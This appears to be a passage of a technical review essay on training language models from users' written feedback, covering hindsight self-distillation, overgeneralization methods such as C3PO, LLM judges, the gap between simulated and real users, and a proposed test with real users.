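2. It gives the model x again, but adds o to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The model's probabilities with this prompt are the hindsight policy, π(· | x, o).
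3. It calculates how probable each token of the old response would have been under the hindsight policy. The model doesn't write a new response.
4. It adjusts the weights to bring the ordinary policy closer to the hindsight policy.

The comparison gives every token a score, called its advantage:

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

where y_i is the i-th token and y_<i stands for the tokens before it. A negative advantage means that the user's message made the token less likely, so training discourages it. A positive advantage means that training encourages it.

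In the paper's example, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are made up to illustrate the calculation.

| Token | Before the complaint | With the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
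| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Most of the blame falls on the comma, because the model could have stopped instead of writing it. The later words get little or none, since each word's probability depends on the words already written. After "YES, water is", the word "wet" is likely whether or not the user complained.

The training loss adds up the difference between the two policies at every position:

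L = Σ_i KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π(· | x, o, y_<i) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The system holds the hindsight policy fixed during each update, so only the ordinary policy moves. Suppose the model's only options after "YES" are to write a comma or to stop. It gives each a probability of 0.50 before the complaint, and 0.05 and 0.95 with it. The loss at this position is

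0.50 × log(0.50 / 0.05) + 0.50 × log(0.50 / 0.95) ≈ 0.83

It reaches zero when the model gives the comma a probability of 0.05 without seeing any complaint. In practice, the researchers use only the token the model wrote, which produces the same update on average.

If the user changes the subject, the method learns very little. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. The method also can't teach the model a correction that the model doesn't know how to make. After reading the statistician's complaint that "we must analyse everyone randomised", a model might give "p = 0.08" a lower probability. But the method only adjusts the probabilities of words, so it can't raise the probability of the right figure unless the model can calculate it.

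### Does the method maximize what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues connect the advantage to a hidden reward r(x, y), which measures how much the user values a response. The connection depends on two assumptions, which they describe as idealized. The user's reply must follow

p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o))

which means that users are more likely to send replies that bring them a higher reward. The model must also treat the reply as evidence in the way Bayes' theorem prescribes:

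π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) × p(o | x, y)

Under these assumptions, the advantage of a whole response, averaged over the replies that the user might send, is

E[ log ( π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ) ] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

r(x, y) is the average of r(x, y, o) over those replies, and Z(x, y) is a normalization term equal to the average of exp(r(x, y, o)) over the replies usual for x. The researchers conclude that the method can be seen as implicitly maximizing the user's reward.

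The formula doesn't guarantee that training favours the response the user prefers, because Z also depends on the response. Suppose a user values one summary ten points more than another, regardless of what they go on to say about it. Then r and log Z are both ten points higher for the preferred summary, so r − log Z is the same for both summaries. Real users also depart from the first assumption. The people Sharma and colleagues interviewed often gave up or opened a new chat, which leaves no reply to learn from. Experiments provide better evidence for the method than the formula does.

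### Training on real conversations

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the dataset of ChatGPT logs selected because they contain feedback. These conversations supplied about 50,000 triples. The table shows each model's scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B-SFT | Olmo3-7B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
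| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most scores rose slightly. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, made the largest gain on AlpacaEval, but its maths and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret users' replies less reliably. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead of the selected ones, Qwen3-8B still improved on general requests (49.3 to 50.7), but its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

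The users' replies contained useful information that the responses in the logs didn't. Older GPT models had written those responses, and fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate them lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying them.

Because the replies came from real people, the result is unusually good evidence that ordinary complaints can improve a model. But the researchers pooled everyone's replies and tested the model on general benchmarks. A standard that one user held and few others shared would have had little effect on the weights.

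### Personalization with simulated users

To test whether the method can learn one person's preferences, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to summarize Reddit posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. Qwen3-8B simulated the user and judged the results. The system updated the trained model's weights after every 16 replies. After 50 replies, or about three updates, the judge chose the trained model's summaries over the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons. After 200 replies, the figure was over 95%.

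In another run, the user's preferences reversed after 250 replies, and the model soon adapted. This is encouraging because people's criteria often drift. In a third experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences, on matters such as emojis and filler praise, one after another, with 500 replies for each. It kept the earlier preferences while learning the later ones.

These simulated users were much easier to learn from than real ones. They commented on every response, stuck to their profiles and never complained about anything else. The judge considered only style, tone, formatting, length and complexity, and was instructed to ignore factual errors. Each preference also applied to every request, so a model would not have been penalized for overgeneralizing it.

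The researchers also tried putting the user's full profile in the original model's prompt. Training worked as well as this, and sometimes better, which suggests that training can teach the model aspects of a style that a short description doesn't convey. But for a preference that fits in a sentence, prompting worked about as well and didn't require 200 replies.

One of the paper's examples shows how training could apply a request too broadly. A user asks the model to rewrite an email in a formal, professional tone, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative advantages. Kleine Buening and colleagues say the model will therefore write more formally when this user needs help with work emails. The user may have wanted that, or may have asked for a formal tone only because this email was to an unusually formal client.

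Training can also exaggerate a preference. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a different method, which trains a model on pairs of responses and feedback and then asks it for responses that would earn positive feedback. When that positive feedback included praise for conciseness, the model's short answers earned more praise, and training on them made the next answers shorter still, until the length of its output collapsed. A user who asks for shorter answers has some minimum length in mind but rarely states it.

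*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) applies similar training to personal agents while people use them. It draws on users' repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback to evaluate the agent's last action and determine how to improve it.

### Feedback that follows the response

The form of the feedback affects what a model learns from self-distillation. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 maths problems in three ways. One used reinforcement learning, with feedback only on whether the final answer was right. The other two used self-distillation, with either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique in the teacher's prompt. A larger model that could see the reference solution wrote each critique by copying the student's correct steps, replacing the first wrong step and continuing from there in the student's style.

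| Feedback | Average accuracy | Problems where the most common answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 19.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 13 of 30 |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 17 of 30 |

Each model attempted the 30 test problems 12 times. The researchers saved several versions of each model during training and reported the best result for each measure on these same problems, so all the figures are probably too high.

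The token advantages suggest why the critique helped. The reference solution often used different notation or a different method from the student's, so the teacher gave low probabilities to nearly all of the student's tokens, even when the student's solution was entirely correct. With the critique, the advantages were negative mainly around the mistake.

A user's correction gives a much clearer training signal if it changes only the faulty sentence. If the statistician rewrote the whole summary from scratch, training would discourage every phrase that the statistician happened to word differently, including those that nobody objected to.

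Quoting the student's mistake can reinforce it. When the critic copied the wrong step and then corrected it, the wrong step got a positive advantage. Kara and Ersoy attribute this to language models' tendency to repeat sequences already in their prompt. Writing only "This step is correct" didn't work either, because without the student's wording in the prompt, the teacher drifted towards other ways of saying the same thing.

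People naturally quote what they object to. If the statistician wrote, "You say 'no effect', but we need a probability", the quotation might make "no effect" more likely under the hindsight policy. Nobody has tested this with users' complaints, and the experiment covered only maths problems and one small model. A developer could check for the problem by looking at the advantage computed for the quoted words before training on them.

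### Feedback written by another model

Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, train a model to tailor its answers to the person asking. A second language model, rather than the user, writes the feedback, based on the user's past questions and a "narrative", the detailed description the user posted with the current question. The system, called VAC, repeats two stages for three rounds.

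1. *Train the feedback model.* The model that answers questions writes a response, and the feedback model writes 16 different comments on it. The answering model revises its response once for each comment. The system scores the revisions against a list of things the user wanted the answer to cover, then trains the feedback model on the comment that led to the best revision.
2. *Train the answering model.* The improved feedback model comments on new responses. The answering model revises them and learns to produce the revised versions directly, without feedback.

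Both models are versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. On LaMP-QA, a benchmark of questions with personal narratives, VAC scored 0.469 out of 1. Reinforcement learning that used only the numerical score reached 0.442, and the best other method, which plans its answer first, reached 0.453. VAC did slightly worse than both on questions about art and entertainment. In 100 comparisons with the planning method, human annotators preferred VAC in 44%, preferred the planning method in 23%, and judged the rest to be ties. The annotators had not asked the questions themselves and judged the answers from the narratives.

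One of the paper's examples shows a weakness in the training data. A user making turkey stock on the stovetop asked how to tell when it was done. The feedback model recommended covering different types of bone. The revised answer did so, but it said that turkey bones take longer than beef bones, then gave 6 to 8 hours for turkey and up to 12 for beef. The score measures whether an answer covers the right topics, so a revision can score well while contradicting itself.

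VAC trains one model for all users. This avoids storing separate weights for each user, but the weights therefore contain no individual's standards. The model learns to use a person's past questions, which the system still has to retrieve and put in the prompt. The comparison supports training on written comments rather than scores alone, but it doesn't show how well the method would work with comments from users, who know things that their past questions don't reveal.

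### Modelling one person's reasons

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, train on individual people's reasons. Four annotators read about 500 pairs of texts, decided whether the first text implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a sentence to explain each label. They could disagree on a label or choose the same one for different reasons.

To predict what annotator j will say about text pair i, the system joins three lists of numbers:

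z_ij = [h ; u_j ; m_j]

Here h represents the text pair, u_j is a set of numbers that the system learns for this annotator, and m_j represents the annotator's age, gender, nationality and education. A classifier uses z_ij to predict the annotator's labels. A separate language model then generates the explanation. In the "post-hoc" version, it receives the predicted labels and a text description of the annotator. In the "bridge" version, it also receives z_ij, converted into a form it can use directly.

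The bridge version scored an F1 of 93.9 on label prediction and the post-hoc version scored 92.3, compared with 70.5 for an earlier classifier without explanations. Sarumi and colleagues attribute the improvement to modelling the explanations. This is hard to reconcile with their design, because training the explanation model doesn't change the classifier in either version. Other differences from the earlier classifier may be responsible.

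The generated explanations were only moderately close in meaning to the real ones, with an average similarity of 53.4 out of 100 for the bridge version. A more informative test would check whether an explanation generated for one annotator resembles that person's reasons more than the other three annotators'. The test set had 50 text pairs, and three of the four annotators were Chinese master's students in their twenties, so the study can't show much about the effect of background.

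A learned u_j is still attractive because it takes far less space than a separate model. However, each annotator supplied over 360 explained labels for training, all for the same narrow task, while a chatbot user might explain only a handful of errors across very different tasks.

### Overgeneralization

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied what happens when a model learns from feedback that applies only in some situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They collected 100 such instructions. The researchers wrote half and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Their method, C3PO, turns each instruction into training data with three kinds of request. For the instruction to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation, examples are:

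- *In scope:* "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- *Near scope:* "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" This resembles the requests that the instruction covers, but the instruction doesn't apply.
- *Out of scope:* "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope requests, and the out-of-scope ones come from an existing dataset. The model answers all of them without the instruction. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the instruction, so that each in-scope request x has an original answer y⁻ and a revised answer y⁺. Training minimizes

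L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near scope)

The first term teaches the model to prefer the revised answers. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model:

L_DPO = −E log σ( log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely, and y⁻ less likely, than they were under the original model. The other two terms use ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), L_SFT = −E log π(y | x), where y is the original model's answer. They train the model to keep answering as before when the instruction doesn't apply. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly they do so.

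The researchers tested C3PO on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. In the table, adherence measures how much better the model followed the instruction on in-scope requests than it had originally, and the best score is 1. Unwanted change measures how much its behaviour shifted on near-scope and out-of-scope requests, and the best score is 0.

| Method | Adherence in scope | Unwanted change elsewhere | Overall |
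|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Prompt, with reasoning about scope first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Fine-tuning on revised and unchanged answers | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on in-scope requests only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

(The overall score is the average of adherence and one minus unwanted change.)

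Putting the instruction in the prompt produced the best adherence, but it also changed many answers that should have stayed the same. C3PO reduced these unwanted changes by about 70%, but it also reduced adherence by about a sixth. DPO without the two protective terms was the worst method on both measures. A developer who trains only on examples of a user's complaint should therefore expect the model to also change answers that the complaint doesn't apply to.

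C3PO can only enforce the boundaries that GPT-4 draws. For the statistician's rule, "we must analyse everyone randomised", GPT-4 would have to guess whether a request for a per-protocol analysis is in scope. If it listed the request as in scope, the model would learn to include everyone there too, and if it listed it as near scope, the model would learn not to apply the rule. Either way, the guess would be in the training data, where the user wouldn't see it. The 100 instructions in the experiment were easier because all of them were designed to apply only in certain contexts. GPT-4 also did most of the scoring, so the experiment mainly measures whether C3PO follows GPT-4's judgement of where an instruction applies.

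Newer models still overgeneralize, at least when a preference is stored in their memory rather than their weights. *PairPref* (2026) has 1,227 pairs of situations, and in each pair a preference should affect the answer in only one situation. When the eight models tested wrote their own replies, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs. *BenchPreS* (2026) found that models that were better at applying preferences where appropriate also misapplied them more often. Neither reasoning nor prompting for more selective use fully solved the problem.

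*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) describes the task as choosing "apply" or "suppress" for every preference on every request. For a user with 12 standards, the model would therefore make 12 decisions per request, and "suppress" may be the right choice for most of them. A written rule can include its scope, but with C3PO the scope exists only in the training examples and their effect on the weights.

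### What the user can't read or undo

The statistician could read, narrow or delete a written rule, but couldn't do the same with a change in the weights. Developers can inspect the token advantages from a single reply, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did, to see which words training encouraged or discouraged, but these don't show which future requests the change will affect. To find out what the model has learned, the user has to try requests and look for differences in the replies.

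The user can't easily withdraw a lesson either. Further replies can reverse it, as they did when the simulated user's preferences flipped, but the user has to keep correcting the model until the old behaviour disappears. The developer could restore an earlier copy of the weights, but this would also remove everything the model had learned since. Retraining without the unwanted explanation is more precise, but it requires the developer to have kept all the other explanations.

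One user's standards also shouldn't affect another user's answers, so each user needs a separate copy of the weights or an adapter. A copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An adapter is a much smaller set of numbers that the system adds to the shared weights when that user makes a request. Stephan and colleagues used a common type called LoRA, which represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two narrow ones. They set the narrow dimension to 64, so storing the change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or roughly 3% as many.

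Giving each explanation its own adapter could make lessons easier to withdraw. Stephan and colleagues trained separate adapters for two instructions and added them together. Across ten such pairs, the combined model followed both instructions about as well as when it had learned each one alone, with no more unwanted change. Leaving out an adapter would then remove its instruction. The researchers didn't test larger collections or conflicting instructions, and a user still couldn't edit an adapter to narrow its scope. Adapters also depend on the model they were trained with, so a developer who replaces the model has to train them again from the original explanations.

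Even a successful update only makes the model more likely to follow a user's rule. This is often good enough for style, where one stray emoji does little harm. For a requirement as strict as the statistician's, the model could follow the rule in 95 summaries out of 100 without indicating which five left patients out.

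## Testing whether a user's standards have been learned

Suppose the statistician explains that the analysis must include everyone randomised, and the model corrects its summary. This shows that the model can follow the explanation while it is still in the conversation, but not that next month's summary will include everyone, or that the model will write a per-protocol result when the team wants one. Testing whether the model has learned the statistician's standards requires new requests and someone to judge the answers by those standards, which only the statistician can specify.

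Even the user's own verdicts are an inconsistent measure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the person. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of those pairs, and in 74% of the ones where they had first called one answer much better.

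If each person has a stable preference and each judgement misses it by chance, 68% agreement between a person's repeated judgements means that a single judgement matches the preference about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Even a system that knew the preference perfectly would therefore seem wrong about one time in five. People may be more consistent about binding rules than about which of two answers they like.

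### Does the content of feedback help?

Researchers disagree about whether the content of users' complaints improves a model's answers at all, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure improvement.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses that users had complained about in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. It wrote one version from the user's request alone and another from the request, the old response and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. On the LMSYS conversations, the version informed by the complaint won 19% of comparisons when the reward model was given only the request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint.

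The researchers also fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. Each cell gives two scores, the first after training on rewrites made without the complaint and the second after training on rewrites made with it.

| Conversations and model | MT-Bench | WildBench |
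|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely. Only the version informed by the complaint had access to the old response, which a weaker model had written, so another possible explanation is that the rewrite copied some of that response's faults.

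Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in September 2026, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, that the feedback was useful and the evaluation was at fault. In their experiments, both versions revise the same faulty response, so only the feedback differs. They took 500 difficult questions, on subjects such as programming and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then damaged each answer in four ways:

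- It reversed a cause and its effect.
- It deleted a crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every user.
- It swapped a key name or number for a related but wrong one.
- It reversed a piece of logic, such as "true" and "false".

This produced 2,000 damaged answers, and Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint about each. Another 1,000 cases came from real conversations. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised every response with and without the feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the feedback and decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. It also acted as an LLM judge, choosing the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column covers only the cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the revision without it didn't.

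| Data and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only fixed revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Synthetic, small | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real, large | 70% | 89% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Real, small | 26% | 53% | 54.0% of 274 |

(For the small model on synthetic data, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% instead of the figures in its tables.)

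More specific feedback helped more. On the synthetic data, the small model fixed about 60% of the answers when the feedback only marked them wrong, 66% when it described the problem, and 81% when it explained how to fix it.

When the fault was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the original over the damaged one at least 96.6% of the time. But the revisions made with and without feedback differed in many other ways. Those made with feedback changed more of the content, while those made without it focused more on tone and formatting, and the judge often preferred the latter. The judge was also less accurate on problems that a strong model couldn't fix without help.

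The figures for real conversations are much less certain than those for synthetic data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared automatic verdicts with a person's on whether a revision had fixed the problem. Agreement was high on synthetic data (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81) but weak on 63 real cases (0.24). Some of the supposedly fixed revisions may therefore have been no better than the others, in which case the judge made fewer mistakes than one would infer from the 34% and 54% figures. The 54.6% for synthetic data is more trustworthy but still poor. The researchers could not compare it with human choices because their annotators found such long responses too hard to compare.

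The reply could explain why complaints seemed useless when Liu and colleagues gave their reward model only the request. It doesn't explain the 48%, because by then they had also given the model the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so the losses on WildBench remain unexplained.

The reply reveals little about personal standards because the researchers deliberately removed complaints that depended on them. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint doesn't apply to everyone who wants pasta. A model filtered out such complaints, along with matters of taste such as "Make it shorter", and kept 47.9% of the total. The discarded complaints matter most for learning what an individual user counts as an error. An LLM judge would probably do worse on them, since general knowledge wouldn't reveal that this user is vegan.

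### Can a model stand in for the user?

An LLM judge can still mispredict a user's preferences when it is given information about that user. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an LLM judge read each person's memories and predicted which of two answers they would prefer. It was right in 59.6% of the 291 pairs where the person had a clear preference. The judge chose the answer that used memories in many more pairs than people did, so a developer who relied on it would reward visible personalization that users may not want.

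A model trained on some participants' choices correctly predicted other participants' choices 72.8% of the time. Because it had seen no judgements from the people whose choices it predicted, it had learned how people in general like an assistant to use memories.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, compared automatic tests with the opinions of real users. Their system, MyScholarQA, infers a researcher's interests from a set of papers, suggests ways to tailor a report, and writes it. It did well with simulated users and LLM judges. When 21 researchers used it for their own questions, they were satisfied with 73% of its output, but their complaints revealed nine common faults that the automatic tests had missed. For example, the system made broad claims about a user that were true of only some of their papers, and suggested changes that would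 have made a report too narrow.

Balepur and colleagues then gave four LLM judges a definition of each fault, six examples and the information the users had seen. None predicted users' satisfaction significantly better than always guessing the more common answer. Better prompts or newer models might change this result. Few researchers would notice such a failure, because only two of the 31 papers on personalization at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, included a study with real end users.

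### What the available tests miss

Each of the tests in use checks something worth knowing, but a system could pass any of them without having learned the user's standard.

| Test | What success suggests | How a system could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the criticised response | It can act on the explanation | Make the one change the user asked for |
| Predict the user's next comment | It knows what concerns this user | Find fault with every passage |
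| Do new tasks after learning is frozen | The lesson carries over | Apply the rule everywhere |
| Answer in paired situations, one outside the scope | It knows when the rule applies | Learn the scope that the test's designers had in mind |

The comment-prediction test by Yoshida and colleagues includes only passages that drew a comment. The frozen test of TellOnce by Zhou and colleagues counts only violations of preferences that apply, so it penalizes applying a preference too broadly only when doing so breaks another preference or spoils the task.

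*PairPref* tests for overgeneralization directly. Models handled both situations correctly in 24% to 66% of pairs when they chose from four replies, but in only 4% to 18% when they wrote their own. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason to test what a system writes as well as what it selects.

In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when selecting from a list, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The benchmark counts that reply as a failure, though someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer to wait. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on when the preferences in a sample of pairs applied, which shows that the intended answers were clear to outsiders, but those answers could still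 be wrong for a particular person.

A test also needs a fair definition of misuse. Under the scoring instructions for *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use memories, an answer misuses a preference only when the preference controls part of a decision outside its valid scope. Merely mentioning or accommodating the preference isn't penalized. The instructions also describe the opposite failure, discarding a preference that is still useful. Without a check for that failure, a system could avoid overgeneralizing by ignoring the user's preferences.

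### How well simulated users match real ones

Simulated users avoid the problem of scope because the researcher writes the standard and its exceptions, and so knows the right answer. They can also comment on hundreds of responses or reverse a preference on schedule, which few people would do. But a system that learns from simulated users may not learn as well from people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely simulated users resemble real people in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves airline and shop customers. Language models normally play the customers. The researchers had 451 people play them on the same 165 tasks and compared the results with those of 31 simulators. They scored each simulator's resemblance to people from 0 to 100, averaging measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of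 the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The simulators were too easy to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give more details at once, complain less angrily when something went wrong, and rate the agent higher. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When the researchers told one simulator how people act, some of its behavior improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

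These differences probably make learning from explanations look easier than it is. A simulator that politely states its whole requirement gives a learner much more to learn from than a person who writes "try again". The study may understate the gap, because the people were also playing customers whose goals the researchers had written, not trying to express their own standards.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports better results for simulators. It used 909 conversations in which people worked with a model on mathematics or on writing a document. When simulators received a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings of assistants correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect. Such ratings are useful for comparing assistants, but the correlation doesn't show that a simulator would object to the same passage as the person it imitates, or for the same reason.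 The simulator in the TellOnce study usually predicted correctly when a researcher would complain, but often gave a different complaint.

Other comparisons of real and simulated users also found both similarities and differences, including *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), which compared them under almost identical conditions. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), an LLM judge scored 998 real WildChat messages and a model's reconstructions of them on how user-like they were. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs and lower in 11.8%. The largest difference was in how the messages paced information, which fits the finding that simulators reveal too much at once.

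*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with simulators and then tested them with people. It recommends basing simulators on real human behaviour instead of asking a model to play a role. The gap that appeared with people also appeared when the assistants were tested with simulators they hadn't trained with. A developer who can't recruit users should therefore at least test with a simulator that wasn't used in training.

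Simulation is better at ruling methods out than at confirming that they work. If a system can't learn a fixed rule from a patient, consistent simulated user, it is unlikely to learn one from a busy person who is still deciding what the rule is. If it succeeds, the developer has a reason to try it with people.

### A test with real users

A more direct test would measure whether a system can predict a real person's objections to responses that the person hasn't yet judged. None of these studies included this test in full. It could be run with 40 people who do similar work, such as trial statisticians, as follows.

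1. *Collect requests.* Each person supplies 40 requests from their own work, and a model answers them. The researchers put 20 in a teaching set and 20 in a test set, keeping related requests together so that the system can't succeed by recognising a near copy.
2. *Teach.* The person accepts or rejects each teaching response and explains every rejection. The system stores what it has learned, and the researchers then freeze it.
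3. *Predict.* For each test response, the system predicts whether the person will reject it, and why. The researchers keep these predictions hidden.
4. *Judge.* The person accepts or rejects the test responses and explains any objections.
5. *Compare reasons.* The person then reads the predicted reasons, without knowing which system produced them, and marks those that match their own.

The test set should include requests near the edge of a standard's scope. For the statistician, these might be requests for a labelled per-protocol result and for a summary of a rival company's paper. The statistician decides whether each response is acceptable, so the researchers don't have to guess the scope in advance.

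The same system should also make predictions from three other sources of information. The first is another user's record, from someone in the same field. If this works just as well, the system has learned what statisticians generally want and nothing particular to this one. (Averaging over several colleagues would guard against choosing one who happens to think alike.) The second is the user's own verdicts on the teaching responses with the explanations removed. The third is no information about any user. Two differences then matter most:

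personal gain = A(own record) − A(another user's record)

explanation gain = A(own record) − A(own ratings only)

A is balanced accuracy, the average of the system's accuracy on rejected responses and its accuracy on accepted ones. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because a system that never predicts an objection would be right 70% of the time for someone who rejects 6 of 20 responses. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. Suppose the system scores 76% with the user's own record, 70% with a colleague's and 71% with ratings only. The personal gain is 6 points and the explanation gain is 5, so the system could have achieved most of its success without the user's explanations.

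The test would produce 800 judgements. If predictions from two sources of information differ in a fifth of cases, the standard error of the difference in ordinary accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to be similar. For a single person with 20 judgements, the standard error is 10 points. The test could therefore show that one method works better than another on average, but not that a system has learned a particular user's standards.

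Each person should also judge a few test responses again a week later. If people often contradict themselves, a low score may reflect their inconsistency more than the system's failure to learn. Explaining might itself change what people reject, as it changed political attitudes in the experiment by Strandberg and colleagues. A second group who accept or reject the teaching responses without explaining why would help reveal this.

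Users decide what their standards are, but they can overlook a violation. The statistician can't tell from "p = 0.08" whether patients are missing, so the materials should include the number analysed. After the blind judgements, the researchers could also show the statistician any predicted objections that he or she hadn't raised and ask whether these are real faults. Because people readily accept plausible reasons, the researchers should mix in predictions made from a colleague's record. If the statistician accepts those almost as often as predictions made from his or her own record, the agreement is little evidence that the system has learned this user's standards. The researchers should report these answers separately and leave the original verdicts unchanged.

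A model can correctly predict a user's judgments and still break the user's rules in its own answers. In a final round, the model would therefore answer new requests using each source of information, and the user would accept or reject the answers without knowing which source the model had used.

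## When the user's explanation is mistaken or harmful

A test that treats the user's judgments as correct can't show that the user is wrong. A system could predict every objection a statistician makes and still have learned a false belief or a harmful rule.

Suppose a different statistician reads a trial summary that covers everyone randomised and replies, "That's wrong. We leave out patients who stopped taking the drug." The next sentence could be any of these:

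- *A convention.* "This is the per-protocol table, and the main analysis is in the table above." The model should do as the user asks.
- *A false claim offered as a convention.* "In our field, everyone knows it makes no difference to the comparison." This sounds like a custom, but it is a statement about the world.
- *A harmful standard.* "Most of them stopped because of side effects, and we don't want to worry doctors." The summary would make the drug look safer than it is.

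An example shows why the claim in the second case is false. Suppose 100 patients take the drug and 100 take a placebo. In the drug group, 20 patients stop because of side effects and don't improve, and 60 of the other 80 improve. In the placebo group, nobody stops and 60 improve. The improvement rate is 60% in both groups, so the drug does no better than the placebo. Leaving out the patients who stopped raises the drug's rate to 75% and makes it look better than the placebo.

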